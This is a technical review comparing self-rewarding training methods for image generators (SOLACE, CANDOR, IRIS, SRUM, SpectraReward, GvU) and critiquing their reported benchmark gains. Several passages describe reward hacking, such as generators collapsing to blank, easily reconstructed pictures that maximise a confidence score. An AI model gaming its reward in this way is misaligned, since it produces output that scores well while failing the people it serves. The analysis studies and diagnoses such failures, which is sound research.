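| UnifiedReward | 3.08 | 3.11 |

The preference scores barely moved. A rise of 0.07 in PickScore means that people are predicted to choose the new picture 52% of the time. Kim and Cho acknowledge that self-confidence doesn't align strongly with human preference. At 1024 × 1024, twice the training width and height, GenEval and text-rendering scores still rose, but ImageReward fell from 1.15 to 1.00 and HPSv2.1 from 0.305 to 0.283.

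The choice of prompts also mattered. Training on prompts from GenEval or Pick-a-Pic raised the text rendering score only from 0.61 to 0.62, while the GenEval score still reached 0.70 or 0.71. The self-confidence reward needed no labels, but most of the gain in text rendering depended on a person choosing prompts that targeted it.

Kim and Cho also ran a user study with 40 participants and about 3,600 responses. Each participant saw a picture from the original generator next to one from the trained generator and chose which was more realistic and appealing, and which matched the text better. They could also answer "same". Participants chose the trained generator's pictures more often on both questions. The paper gives no margin of error, but the study is direct evidence about real quality, which most work on this reward lacks.

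The theory of sharpening predicts some loss of diversity from this kind of training. Kim and Cho tested for this by generating 64 pictures for each of 50 prompts and measuring how far apart their CLIP vectors were. The average distance was 0.952 before training and 0.955 after, so the trained generator was not converging on one picture per prompt. CLIPScore also barely changed on prompts with rare combinations of concepts, although it is a weak test for such prompts.

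Results on other generators were mixed. For the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 model, GenEval rose from 0.51 to 0.58 and text rendering from 0.68 to 0.74, but HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores fell. FLUX.1-dev improved from 0.61 to 0.65 in text rendering and stayed at 0.66 on GenEval.

### Scoring with the current model or a frozen copy

The scorer can be either the current generator, which changes during training, or a frozen copy of the original. Kim and Cho tried both. Training with the current model as scorer gave 0.71 on GenEval and 0.67 on text rendering. Training with the frozen copy gave 0.69 and 0.61, which left text rendering no better than before training.

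Kim and Cho suggest that the model's estimates of its own confidence become more reliable as the model improves. This is plausible, but they did not measure the scorer's reliability at different stages, so the experiment doesn't establish it.

A changing scorer also makes the training curve harder to interpret. If an update makes the network more accurate at denoising the kind of picture it usually draws, average self-confidence rises even if the pictures stay the same. A rise that is equal across a group has no effect in GRPO, so this needn't harm training. But a developer can't tell how much of the rise came from changes in the pictures and how much from changes in the scorer. Scoring the pictures from each stage with a frozen copy of the network would at least keep the standard fixed.

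### Collapse to textureless pictures

SOLACE sometimes fails completely: self-confidence surges, and the generator starts producing blank or textureless pictures. Kim and Cho found that applying the updates to more than the last 60% of the denoising steps caused this, as did generating the training pictures without guidance. A KL penalty alone did not prevent the failure in either case.

The arithmetic of the reward explains why blank pictures score so well. Suppose the network's uncertainty about each number in a latent, before it receives the noisy copy, follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The lowest average squared error it can achieve at noise level $t$ is

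$$\frac{s^2}{(1-t)^2s^2+t^2}.$$

At $t=0.5$, a detailed area with $s=0.4$ has an error of 0.55 and a score of 0.59, while a plain area with $s=0.2$ has an error of 0.15 and a score of 1.87. As $s$ approaches zero, so does the error, and the score approaches 13.8, the maximum set by the constant $\delta$. A blank picture therefore earns close to the maximum reward. This is an extremal case of Goodhart's law, because reconstruction accuracy may be a reasonable sign of quality among ordinary pictures but is useless among blank ones.

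Kim and Cho point out that such a simple formula makes the shortcut easy to recognise, so a developer can change the procedure to block it, which is hard to do with a large preference model. Their main defence is to leave the early denoising steps out of the update. Those steps settle the overall layout, so leaving them out presumably makes it harder for training to empty the whole scene.

The defence is sensitive to group size. Doubling the group from 16 pictures to 32 lowered GenEval to 0.61, text rendering to 0.51 and ImageReward to 0.16, all below the untrained generator's scores. Kim and Cho attribute this partly to reduced variety, because a batch of 64 pictures then covers two prompts instead of four. A larger group also contains more extreme scores, which could speed up over-optimisation.

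### What confidence measures among pictures for one prompt

Given the collapse, SOLACE may also favour simple pictures when training seems to be going well. *CANDOR*, which proposes a rival reward, tests this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before any further training. Its researchers generated 16 pictures for each test prompt, computed the self-confidence of each, and used GenEval and the text-recognition score to judge which were more correct. They measured complexity by the size of each picture's PNG file, since PNG compresses pictures without losing information and plainer pictures make smaller files.

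Within a group, self-confidence had a correlation of −0.75 with complexity on GenEval prompts and −0.74 on text-rendering prompts, so simpler pictures tended to score higher. The researchers also compared pairs of pictures for the same prompt where one was more correct than the other. The more correct picture had the higher self-confidence score in 48% of pairs on GenEval and 51% on text rendering, where chance is 50%.

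These two results are consistent because simplicity was almost unrelated to correctness. The more complex picture was the more correct one in 53% of the GenEval pairs and 50% of the text-rendering pairs, so a reward that mostly measures simplicity is close to random at judging correctness.

Kim and Cho argued that scoring each picture together with its prompt should reduce the risk of rewarding pictures merely for being easy to reconstruct. *CANDOR*'s measurements give this argument little support. Within a group, self-confidence scores with the prompt and with an empty prompt had a correlation of 0.999. The network reconstructs a picture almost entirely from the noisy copy, so the prompt hardly changes the order of the scores.

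Self-confidence did somewhat better under conditions closer to training. With weaker guidance and separate training prompts, it ranked the more correct picture higher in 55% of pairs on GenEval and 52% on text rendering. Its correlation with complexity was still −0.72 on GenEval and −0.65 on text rendering. Such weak information could improve a generator if the remaining errors were random, but the bias towards simplicity is consistent.

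### Rewarding what the prompt explains

*CANDOR* keeps the denoising test but runs it twice on the same noisy latent, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, written $\varnothing$. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two errors:

$$D=\log\text{MSE}(\varnothing)-\log\text{MSE}(c).$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error, and $D$ is large when the prompt makes the picture much easier to reconstruct. If a picture's complexity multiplies both errors by the same factor $h$, that factor disappears:

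$$\log(h\,a)-\log(h\,b)=\log a-\log b .$$

In an invented example, the prompt lowers the error from 0.200 to 0.198 for a plain picture and from 0.600 to 0.576 for a detailed one.

| Picture | Error without prompt | Error with prompt | SOLACE score | CANDOR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.200 | 0.198 | 1.62 | 0.010 |
| Detailed | 0.600 | 0.576 | 0.55 | 0.041 |

SOLACE scores the plain picture far higher, while CANDOR scores the detailed one higher because the prompt reduces its error by 4%, compared with 1% for the plain picture. Reductions this small are realistic, since the prompt reduced the error by only about 2% on average on a fixed set of the untrained generator's pictures.

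The log-ratio resembles pointwise mutual information, which here would measure how strongly a picture and its prompt go together. But the denoising errors give only bounds on the probabilities needed for an exact calculation, and the difference between two bounds guarantees nothing about the exact value. *CANDOR* therefore treats the resemblance as motivation and relies on tests.

In those tests, the log-ratio ranked the more correct picture higher in 60% of pairs on GenEval and 63% on text rendering. Its correlation with complexity was 0.12 and 0.11 respectively. Adding ordinary self-confidence back into the reward lowered the accuracy to 57% and 60% and brought back much of the bias towards simple pictures. A randomly chosen wrong prompt worked about as well as the empty prompt. The log-ratio was least accurate at the lowest noise level, where it was close to chance, presumably because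 the noisy copy already shows almost the whole picture.

An accuracy of 60% is still modest. VQAScore ranked 70% of pairs correctly in the WeGenBench comparison, but those pictures were different and probably easier to rank. The log-ratio's main advantage is that its remaining errors are only weakly related to complexity.

Training on this reward raised all eight of the paper's metrics. GenEval went from 0.687 to 0.706, text rendering from 0.626 to 0.704, PickScore from 22.37 to 22.56 and ImageReward from 0.91 to 1.09. Since the reward compares predictions with and without the prompt, as guidance does, training might only imitate stronger guidance. To check, the researchers ran the untrained generator at five guidance strengths. Its best text-rendering score was 0.644, well below the trained generator's 0.704. Its best GenEval score was 0.690, so much of the small gain on that test may be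 available without training.

Because the model being trained also computes the reward, another possible shortcut is to raise $D$ by getting worse at reconstructing pictures without the prompt. On a fixed set of pictures, the trained model was slightly better at this than the original, so it had not learned this shortcut. Its generated pictures did become somewhat more complex, with files 11% to 12% larger. Some of that increase may come from the requested lettering, and some from the small remaining correlation with complexity.

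### Why the two papers disagree about SOLACE

*CANDOR* also re-measured the generator that Kim and Cho released after SOLACE training and found almost no improvement. The two papers made the same comparison for generators already trained with Flow-GRPO on an external reward.

| Generator | GenEval, Kim and Cho | GenEval, *CANDOR* | Text, Kim and Cho | Text, *CANDOR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
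| Original, then SOLACE | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Trained on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Trained on GenEval, then SOLACE | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Trained on PickScore, then SOLACE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The largest disagreement is over the PickScore-trained generator's GenEval score before SOLACE. Kim and Cho report that PickScore training had reduced the score to 0.54 and that SOLACE then raised it to 0.77, which they present as a sign that SOLACE alleviates reward hacking. *CANDOR* reports a score of 0.75 before SOLACE. If *CANDOR* is right, PickScore training had not damaged prompt-following, and SOLACE slightly lowered the score. Different starting scores also account for about two thirds of the disagreement over how much SOLACE improved the original generator's GenEval score.

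Differences in evaluation can easily change scores by this much. Kim and Cho's main comparison lists the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 model at 0.71 on GenEval, a figure taken from another paper, but their own run of the same model gave 0.51. Their figures for Stable Diffusion XL are 0.55 in one comparison and 0.23 in another. Their main text gives a guidance strength of 7.0 for testing, but their list of settings gives 4.5 for both training and testing. In *CANDOR*'s measurements, raising the untrained generator's guidance strength from 4.5 to 7.0 increased its text rendering score from 0.577 to 0.626, which is most of the gain that Kim and Cho attribute to SOLACE. None of this proves that they tested the two generators under different settings.

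*CANDOR* makes a better-controlled comparison. It tested the original generator and every model trained from it under the same procedure, with the same starting noise for each pair of pictures. GenEval's 553 prompts, with four pictures each, still leave an uncertainty of about one point (0.01), so a change from 0.687 to 0.692 is no evidence of improvement, but a true gain of six points would be easy to detect.

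*CANDOR* also retrained the generator with self-confidence as the reward, using Kim and Cho's reported settings. GenEval fell to 0.474 and text rendering to 0.446. The pictures became much simpler, with the average file size on GenEval prompts falling from 334 to 213 kibibytes. The correlation with complexity predicts this simplification, but the retraining is weaker evidence against SOLACE than the re-measurement. Kim and Cho's released generator had not collapsed in this way, so the two training runs must have differed. A team with a rival method also has less reason to spend time making the older one work. Still, Kim and Cho's own run with groups of 32 was heading in the same direction.

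*CANDOR* is also limited because it is a preprint about a single base model, its main comparisons use automatic metrics, and its training runs use one random seed. Only Kim and Cho asked people to compare the trained model's pictures with the original model's, and an error in a GenEval baseline would not affect those answers. But people may well have preferred SOLACE's pictures for reasons that GenEval and the text-recognition score don't measure, such as cleaner composition, in which case the claimed gains in objects and lettering would remain unconfirmed.

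The bias towards simple pictures is much better established than the size of SOLACE's benefit, because *CANDOR*'s correlations and Kim and Cho's collapsed runs are both evidence of that bias. An independent user study with the released generator, one guidance setting and shared starting noise could settle most of the remaining questions.

### Rewarding uncertainty in generators that use tokens

Chen, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *IRIS*, use the opposite reward on a different kind of generator. They trained Janus-Pro, which doesn't remove noise. It builds a picture as a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a fixed vocabulary of image pieces, much as a language model builds a sentence from pieces of words. At every position, it gives each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability $p_j$. Its certainty at that position is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution $U$ to the model's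 own:

$$\text{certainty}=D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,p)=-\log V-\frac1V\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log p_j .$$

IRIS trains the generator with GRPO and rewards low certainty. With a vocabulary of four tokens, certainty is zero when all four probabilities are equal, 0.12 when they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 2.08 when they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

The idea came from watching certainty during training with ordinary external rewards. Chen and colleagues found that a language model's certainty rose when they trained it on mathematics, but Janus-Pro's certainty about image tokens fell when they trained it on a combination of HPSv2, an object detector and two other judges. They also noticed that high certainty went with plain, uniform pictures and low certainty with vivid, detailed ones. This agrees with *CANDOR*'s finding that confidence mostly tracks simplicity, though the generators and formulas differ.

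Reversing the reward for the image tokens alone, so that it favoured high certainty, quickly lowered the scores from all four judges. At its extreme, rewarding certainty leads to blank pictures. But maximising uncertainty directly, with ordinary gradient steps instead of GRPO, produced meaningless pictures after a few hundred steps, because completely random tokens are the most uncertain. GRPO is safer because it can only reinforce the most uncertain of the pictures that the model drew.

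For Janus-Pro-1B, IRIS did about as well as training on the four external judges together. Chen and colleagues asked 15 people to choose the best of three pictures for each of 100 prompts. They chose the IRIS picture 45% of the time, the externally trained model's 42% and the original model's 13%. Unlike most of the automatic results, this is strong evidence that the pictures became more appealing. However, the researchers had used the WISE benchmark to pick the best checkpoint of each trained model, and some of the 100 prompts came from WISE.

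IRIS rewards uncertainty both in the image tokens and in the scene description that Janus-Pro writes before drawing. During training, the descriptions grew longer and gained unrequested details. When the prompt specified a couch below a potted plant, a description from late in training put the plant in front of the couch. Rewarding uncertainty in the text alone had little effect on the judges' scores, so longer descriptions can't explain the whole gain. Still, some of the added appeal may resemble what Yang and colleagues got from rewriting prompts.

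*CANDOR* objects that reversing ordinary self-confidence would simply reward complex pictures. Rewarding complexity may be enough to help a small generator whose pictures start out too plain, and it would explain why the benefit shrank for the larger Janus-Pro-7B. IRIS raised that model's WISE score for looks from 0.553 to 0.621, but its score for consistency with the prompt fell from 0.434 to 0.421, and its overall score hardly changed.

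## A model's image-understanding part as judge of its own images

SOLACE's reconstruction test is a poor guide to whether a picture matches its prompt. Several methods instead use the understanding part of a unified multimodal model as the judge. This allows a more direct test, because that part can answer questions about the finished picture or describe it. These methods' apparent gains depend heavily on which evaluator scores the trained model's images.

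### Models that recognise what they cannot draw

*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Bagel, an open unified model used in much of this work. One set of its weights handles text and the image features needed for understanding, and another handles the latents that a decoder turns into pictures. The two sets exchange information in every layer, so when Bagel generates an image, the understanding weights process the prompt while the generation weights remove the noise.

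Bagel learned to interpret images sooner than it learned to generate them. It reached 85% of its best average score on understanding benchmarks after about 0.18 trillion training tokens, but needed 0.68 trillion to reach 85% of its best score on GenEval, an image-generation benchmark. This happened even though the main training stage used six times as many image-generation pairs as captioning pairs.

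A model that is worse at generating images can still be as good at understanding them. In *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of X-Omni, a unified model that writes a picture as tokens and then uses a diffusion model to turn them into pixels. One version scored 0.21 on GenEval, a test of image generation, against 0.68 for the regular version, but did slightly better on a broad test of image understanding (50.69 against 49.76).

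A model like this can often reject a wrong picture that it has just drawn, which is the generation-verification gap in visual form.

### How SRUM turns judgements into training

In *SRUM*, Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025) had Bagel's understanding part score separate regions of a picture as well as the whole. The prompts came from the training set of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that combines objects with colours, shapes, textures, numbers and positions. Bagel drew the pictures in its thinking mode, in which it first writes out a more detailed plan.

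The next step is to find the regions. For Bagel, the outside model Segment Anything proposes boxes around the objects, and Bagel's understanding part checks them against the prompt and discards the unsuitable ones. Jin and colleagues argue that Segment Anything isn't a reward model because it assigns no scores. That is fair, but Segment Anything does affect where the scores apply.

The understanding part then names the object in each box and scores it from −1 to 1 for relevance and visual quality. Severe distortions should get between −0.9 and −0.5. In response to a separate question, it also scores the layout of the whole picture, and SRUM rescales that score to between 0 and 1. For example, with the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse", the layout got full marks, the regions showing the horse got 0.95, and the floor got 0. One region, labelled "a microwave", got 0.50, which suggests that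 the microwave was not completely hidden and that the layout score was too high.

SRUM doesn't compare a group of pictures as GRPO does. It trains the generator on its own pictures with the ordinary flow-matching loss, but gives each region a different weight:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\alpha R\odot(v_\theta-(\epsilon-x_0))^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\lVert v_\theta-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2\big].$$

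Here $x_0$ is the latent of the generator's picture, $\epsilon$ is noise and $v_\theta$ is the predicted direction between them. $R$ is the map of regional scores and $\alpha$ is the rescaled layout score. The second part, the reference term, trains the model on the whole picture regardless of its scores. Jin and colleagues got the best results with $\lambda=0.5$.

If both parts average over the latent in the same way, the total weight on any spot is $\alpha R+0.5$. A positive weight makes the generator more likely to draw that spot the same way again, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The last three rows of this table are invented.

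| Region | Regional score $R$ | Layout score $\alpha$ | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-drawn horse | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.45 |
| Floor | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Slightly flawed object | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Badly distorted object | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.40 |
| Badly distorted object in a poor layout | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

Jin and colleagues say a negative score promotes change, but with these settings it does so only when $\alpha R$ is below −0.5. Training still reinforces the slightly flawed object a little. It also reinforces the distorted object in the last row, because a poor layout score shrinks the regional score whether that score is good or bad. In practice, SRUM mostly teaches the generator to imitate its better regions more strongly than its worse ones.

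This caution matters because a negative weight rewards the network for making its prediction error larger, and the first part of the formula doesn't limit how large the error can get. When Jin and colleagues removed the reference term, performance dropped significantly.

The understanding part stays frozen while it scores the pictures, so its standard doesn't shift. The trained model's results on seven understanding benchmarks also hardly changed. The largest relative drop was about 3%, and the score on one test of visual detail rose from 69.3 to 70.0.

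SRUM can't correct an error that the model doesn't detect. In one failure from the paper, the model must draw fruit number 1 + 3 − 2 + 1 from a list in which apple is 1, banana is 2 and watermelon is 3. The answer is watermelon, but the language part usually gets the sum wrong, so the model draws an apple.

### Reading SRUM's gain

The SRUM abstract reports a rise on T2I-CompBench from 82.18 to 88.37. This overstates the effect of training, because the lower score is for Bagel without its thinking mode and the higher one is for the trained model with it. SRUM training raised Bagel's score from 82.18 to 86.55 without thinking and from 84.46 to 88.37 with it, a gain of about four points in either mode. On BLIP3o, another unified model, the gain was only 1.1 points.

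Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, assigned all these scores. The results from GenEval's object detector are much less favourable. All results in the table are for Bagel, run without thinking or, for GenEval, under the paper's standard test.

| Test | Evaluator | Before | After SRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench, all eight categories | Qwen2.5-VL | 82.18 | 86.55 |
| T2I-CompBench, positions | Qwen2.5-VL | 81.52 | 86.92 |
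| T2I-CompBench, numbers | Qwen2.5-VL | 70.40 | 78.52 |
| GenEval, mean of six categories | Detector and CLIP | 0.847 | 0.853 |
| GenEval, positions | Detector | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GenEval, counting | Detector | 0.81 | 0.83 |

These figures can't simply be subtracted from one another. Qwen2.5-VL can give partial credit, while GenEval passes or fails each picture. GenEval's prompts are also different and mostly simpler, and SRUM trained on prompts from the other benchmark. Each GenEval category has roughly 90 prompts with four pictures each, so chance could hide a rise of a few points. Kamath and colleagues also found that GenEval rejects many of Bagel's correct pictures, so better drawing can't remove all of the failures.

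Even the starting score is uncertain. Pan and colleagues list nearly the same GenEval results for untrained Bagel in five of the categories, but 0.63 instead of 0.82 for prompts with two coloured objects. The lower score would put Bagel's mean before SRUM at 0.815 and make the gain almost four points instead of less than one.

T2I-CompBench has its own older evaluators, including a question-answering network for colours and shapes, a detector for positions and CLIPScore for actions. Jin and colleagues also report results from traditional metrics of this kind. On the six categories that both these metrics and Qwen2.5-VL cover, the average gain without thinking was about 2.5 points on the traditional metrics and 3.6 when Qwen2.5-VL scored the images. They say the older metrics miss relations between objects, which is plausible because CLIP handles word order poorly. CLIPScore also varies within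 a narrow range, so including it in an average would make almost any improvement look smaller.

The other explanation is that Qwen2.5-VL and Bagel's understanding part favour similar images. Deng and colleagues started both of Bagel's sets of weights from Qwen2.5, the language model family on which Qwen2.5-VL is also built. They then used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to caption the pictures in 20 million web documents for Bagel's training, and a smaller captioner based on it to describe 45 million video sequences. Bagel was therefore trained partly on captions from a smaller version of the model that later evaluated its images. By the definition used here, the evaluator is a related judge.

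To explain why self-rewarding worked, Jin and colleagues measured how well different scorers agreed with the final evaluator, Qwen2.5-VL, on saved pictures. The correlation was 0.58 for Bagel's understanding part and 0.43 for an outside vision-language model. The higher correlation could mean either better judgement or a closer match to Qwen2.5-VL's errors. Human ratings of the same pictures would distinguish the two.

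Jin and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5-VL itself assigning the rewards. This experiment provides the strongest evidence against the idea that shared preferences alone explain the results.

| Judge during training | T2I-CompBench, with thinking |
|---|---|
| No training | 84.46 |
| UnifiedReward | 85.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 87.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 88.01 |
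| Bagel's understanding part | 88.37 |

The Qwen2.5-VL judges didn't produce the largest gains, as they should have if only closeness to the evaluator mattered. But they and Bagel's understanding part are all related to the evaluator, so a bias that all three share would inflate all three gains. It would take an unrelated evaluator, rather than another related judge, to detect such a bias. The choice of judge also mattered less than the questions it answered. Leaving out the layout score reduced the gains from the two Qwen2.5-VL judges by 1.7 and 2.5 points, several times the difference between the larger Qwen judge and Bagel's own.

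Some of the improvement doesn't depend on a judge. As a control, Jin and colleagues trained Bagel on the same self-made pictures without weighting them. On T2I-ReasonBench, a set of prompts that require reasoning, Bagel scored 43.82 at the start, 45.37 after this plain training and 46.75 after SRUM, so slightly more than half of the gain came without the judge's scores. One likely reason is that Bagel drew the training pictures with thinking, which means writing a plan first, but was tested without it. Plain training could therefore teach it to draw directly what had previously required a plan. On GenEval, plain training lowered the mean to 0.830, so SRUM's weighting at least prevented some damage there.

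The paper and its appendix contain no human study. The gain from SRUM is probably real, since it also appears in the older evaluators' scores, but it may well be smaller than four points. A blind human comparison of a few hundred image pairs would be more informative than another set of scores from Qwen2.5-VL.

### Recovering the prompt from the picture

In *Read It Back*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge a picture by the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the original prompt when shown the picture, rather than by asking the model for a score. They call this method SpectraReward, or Self-SpectraReward when the judge is the understanding part of the generator being trained.

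The calculation takes one pass through the network. The model receives the picture $y$ and the prompt $x_1,\dots,x_T$, and for each token of the prompt it gives the probability of that token after the ones before it. The reward is the average logarithm of these probabilities:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t},\,y).$$

Take the prompt "a photo of four giraffes" and two invented pictures, one with four giraffes and one with three.

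| Token | Probability with four giraffes | Probability with three giraffes |
|---|---|---|
| photo | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| of | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| four | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| giraffes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward | −0.46 | −0.80 |

A wrong count affects only one word of the prompt but lowers the whole reward. Huang and colleagues found that the probability of "two" fell most when the prompt asked for two cats and the picture showed five, and that the probability of "guitar" fell sharply when the picture showed a chair instead of a guitar.

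Some words are easy to guess without looking at the picture, but this doesn't distort the comparison within a group. The probability of the prompt without any picture, $p(x)$, is the same for every picture in the group, so subtracting the group's average removes it. This has a useful consequence. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x)=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y).$$

The right-hand side measures how much the prompt helps to explain the picture, which *CANDOR* approximates with two denoising errors. SpectraReward instead measures how much the picture helps to explain the prompt. This doesn't require the probability of a picture, so SpectraReward has no built-in bias towards the plain pictures that SOLACE rewards.

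A generator could earn a high reward by writing the prompt on the picture, where it would be easy to recover, much as Black and colleagues' generator wrote the number of animals. Huang and colleagues don't report this behaviour, and it wouldn't raise a score based on GenEval's detector. They do acknowledge that the reward is limited to what the prompt states. A prompt for hot coffee implies steam, but leaving the steam out may barely change the reward.

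### The generator's own judge against outside judges

Huang and colleagues trained Bagel separately with each of several judges, using 380 steps and the same reward formula each time. GenEval's detector scored the resulting models in one final evaluation, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored them in the other, on TIIF-Bench. TIIF-Bench tests instruction-following with short and long versions of its prompts.

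| Judge | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Bagel's understanding part | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

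Bagel's own judge did about as well as the best outside one. It was 1.2 points ahead of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on GenEval and slightly behind on both halves of TIIF-Bench, but differences this small could be chance. More notably, a judge with about 7 billion active parameters did about as well as models many times larger. The result also held for OmniGen2, another unified model. Its understanding part, a Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, raised the average over four tests from 79.70 to 84.85, while the 30-billion-parameter outside judge raised it to 83.72.

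These results are better evidence of real improvement than SRUM's main score, because neither GPT-4.1 nor GenEval's detector belongs to the Qwen family. The GenEval gains also came in areas where Bagel had been weak. At the training resolution, its counting score rose from 74.1 to 84.4 and its position score from 71.0 to 81.5. Part of that may come from correct pictures becoming easier for the detector to recognise, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the marks GPT-4.1 gave also rose.

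Huang and colleagues think Bagel's understanding part is a good judge because it shares a tokenizer, an image encoder and training data with the generator, and so interprets the generator's pictures accurately. They didn't test this directly, and another of their results suggests a different explanation. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was a better judge before it was trained to follow instructions, and the generator scored 88.7 on GenEval with that version as judge. The reward requires captioning ability, which later training for other tasks may weaken, so Bagel's understanding part could have an advantage simply because it is good at captioning.

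Judges from outside the family also produced gains, so errors shared with the generator can't be the main source of the improvement. But the experiment doesn't measure the errors that Bagel's drawing and understanding share, and GenEval's common household objects and animals are unlikely to reveal them.

The way the judge assigned its reward mattered far more than which model served as the judge. Huang and colleagues compared three rewards, apparently all with Bagel as the judge, since the best result is identical to the one above.

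| What the judge provides | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| A rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| The probability of "yes" to "Does this figure show…?" | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| The probability of the prompt | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Training on ratings made the generator worse. Coarse ratings produce many ties, and a group-relative method then weights any exception heavily. If 15 of 16 pictures get a 4 and one gets a 5, GRPO's formula gives that one picture an advantage of 3.9, even if the extra point was a mistake. Probabilities rarely tie. So the same model's knowledge can help or harm the generator, depending on how the developer extracts it. SRUM also uses explicit ratings, but it has no group normalisation to magnify errors, and its reference term limits the damage from a bad rating.

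The training algorithm matters nearly as much. The figures above come from a method called advantage weighted matching. With Flow-GRPO, training on the model's own judgements raised GenEval only from 84.0 to 85.3. The algorithm also accounts for most of the paper's apparent advantage on GenEval over AlphaGRPO, an earlier method that breaks the prompt into questions for an outside model. AlphaGRPO's published recipe reached 85.0, but training with its reward reached 88.0 when Huang and colleagues used advantage weighted matching.

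On WISE, Self-SpectraReward raised Bagel's score from 0.70 to 0.76 in thinking mode, where the model writes a plan before drawing, but the score slipped from 0.53 to 0.52 when Bagel drew directly. This fits the idea that a model acting as its own judge adds no new knowledge. The trained generator was better at drawing what the plan described, but still needed the plan to work out what the prompt called for.

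A few of the paper's largest gains need more caution. With an outside judge, the image generator Qwen-Image improved from 32.4 to 60.1 on GenEval 2, but only from 87.9 to 90.5 on the original GenEval. Kamath and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to answer GenEval 2's questions. If Huang and colleagues did the same, two versions of one model served as judge and evaluator. The original GenEval leaves less room for improvement, and GPT-4.1's marks for short prompts rose by ten points, so a good part of the gain is probably real. But 60.1 is well above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's score in Kamath and colleagues' test, and that score was already much higher than the share of pictures that people judged entirely correct.

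Huang and colleagues report no human comparison of the pictures. They warn that the closed loop pulls the generator towards the preferences of the model's own understanding part, which may not match people's, and recommend human evaluation before anyone releases a model trained this way. They also note that the reward doesn't target aesthetics, so a model that follows prompts better won't necessarily make more appealing pictures.

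### GvU and what its reward measures

Pan and colleagues presented nearly the same idea at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. Their method, GvU (generate via understanding), also feeds a finished picture back to the model and computes the probability of each token in the prompt. It then takes the geometric mean:

$$P(x\mid y)=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{L}p(x_j\mid x_{<j},\,y)\Big)^{1/L}.$$

This is SpectraReward without the logarithm, apart from details such as which tokens count. In the giraffe example, the rewards would be 0.63 and 0.45 instead of −0.46 and −0.80. The two formulas rank any group of pictures in the same order but space the rewards differently.

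Pan and colleagues call the reward token-level and its feedback dense, which is true of the calculation but not of what the generator receives. The formula reduces the token probabilities to a single number, which GRPO turns into one advantage for the whole picture. If the word "four" has a low probability, the generator gets no information about which giraffe is missing. Huang and colleagues tried normalising the scores token by token before averaging them, and found no consistent benefit.

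Training on 50,000 prompts about positions, quantities and fine details produced these results for the regular X-Omni.

| Test | Evaluator | Before | After GvU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Detector and CLIP | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| GenEval, counting | Detector | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GenEval++, more complex prompts | GPT-4.1 | 0.282 | 0.404 |
| GenEval++, counting | GPT-4.1 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| GenEval++, position and count together | GPT-4.1 | 0.150 | 0.525 |

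X-Omni, like Bagel, started from Qwen2.5, but neither of these evaluators is a Qwen model. The gain on GenEval is also far too large to be chance. On DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts, the score rose only from 84.08 to 85.68. The fall in counting on GenEval++ may be chance. Every category score there is a multiple of 0.025, which suggests 40 pictures per category and would mean that counting fell from 20 correct pictures to 16. The rise from 6 to 21 in another category is almost certainly not chance.

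Pan and colleagues tested whether the reward responds to details by deleting the words for counts, colours and positions from the prompts, and the reward fell. This is weak evidence, because deleting words also changes how predictable the rest of the sentence is. Huang and colleagues ran a better test with the cats and the guitar, keeping the prompt fixed and changing the picture, but they measured only a handful of pairs.

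GvU raised the GenEval score of the weaker version of X-Omni by 138%, from 0.21 to about 0.50, and that of the regular version by 19%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the reward is more effective when the gap between understanding and drawing is wider. The result fits that explanation, but the weaker version also had far more room to improve, so almost any useful reward might have helped it more. Separating the two explanations would require comparing generators that draw equally well but differ in understanding.

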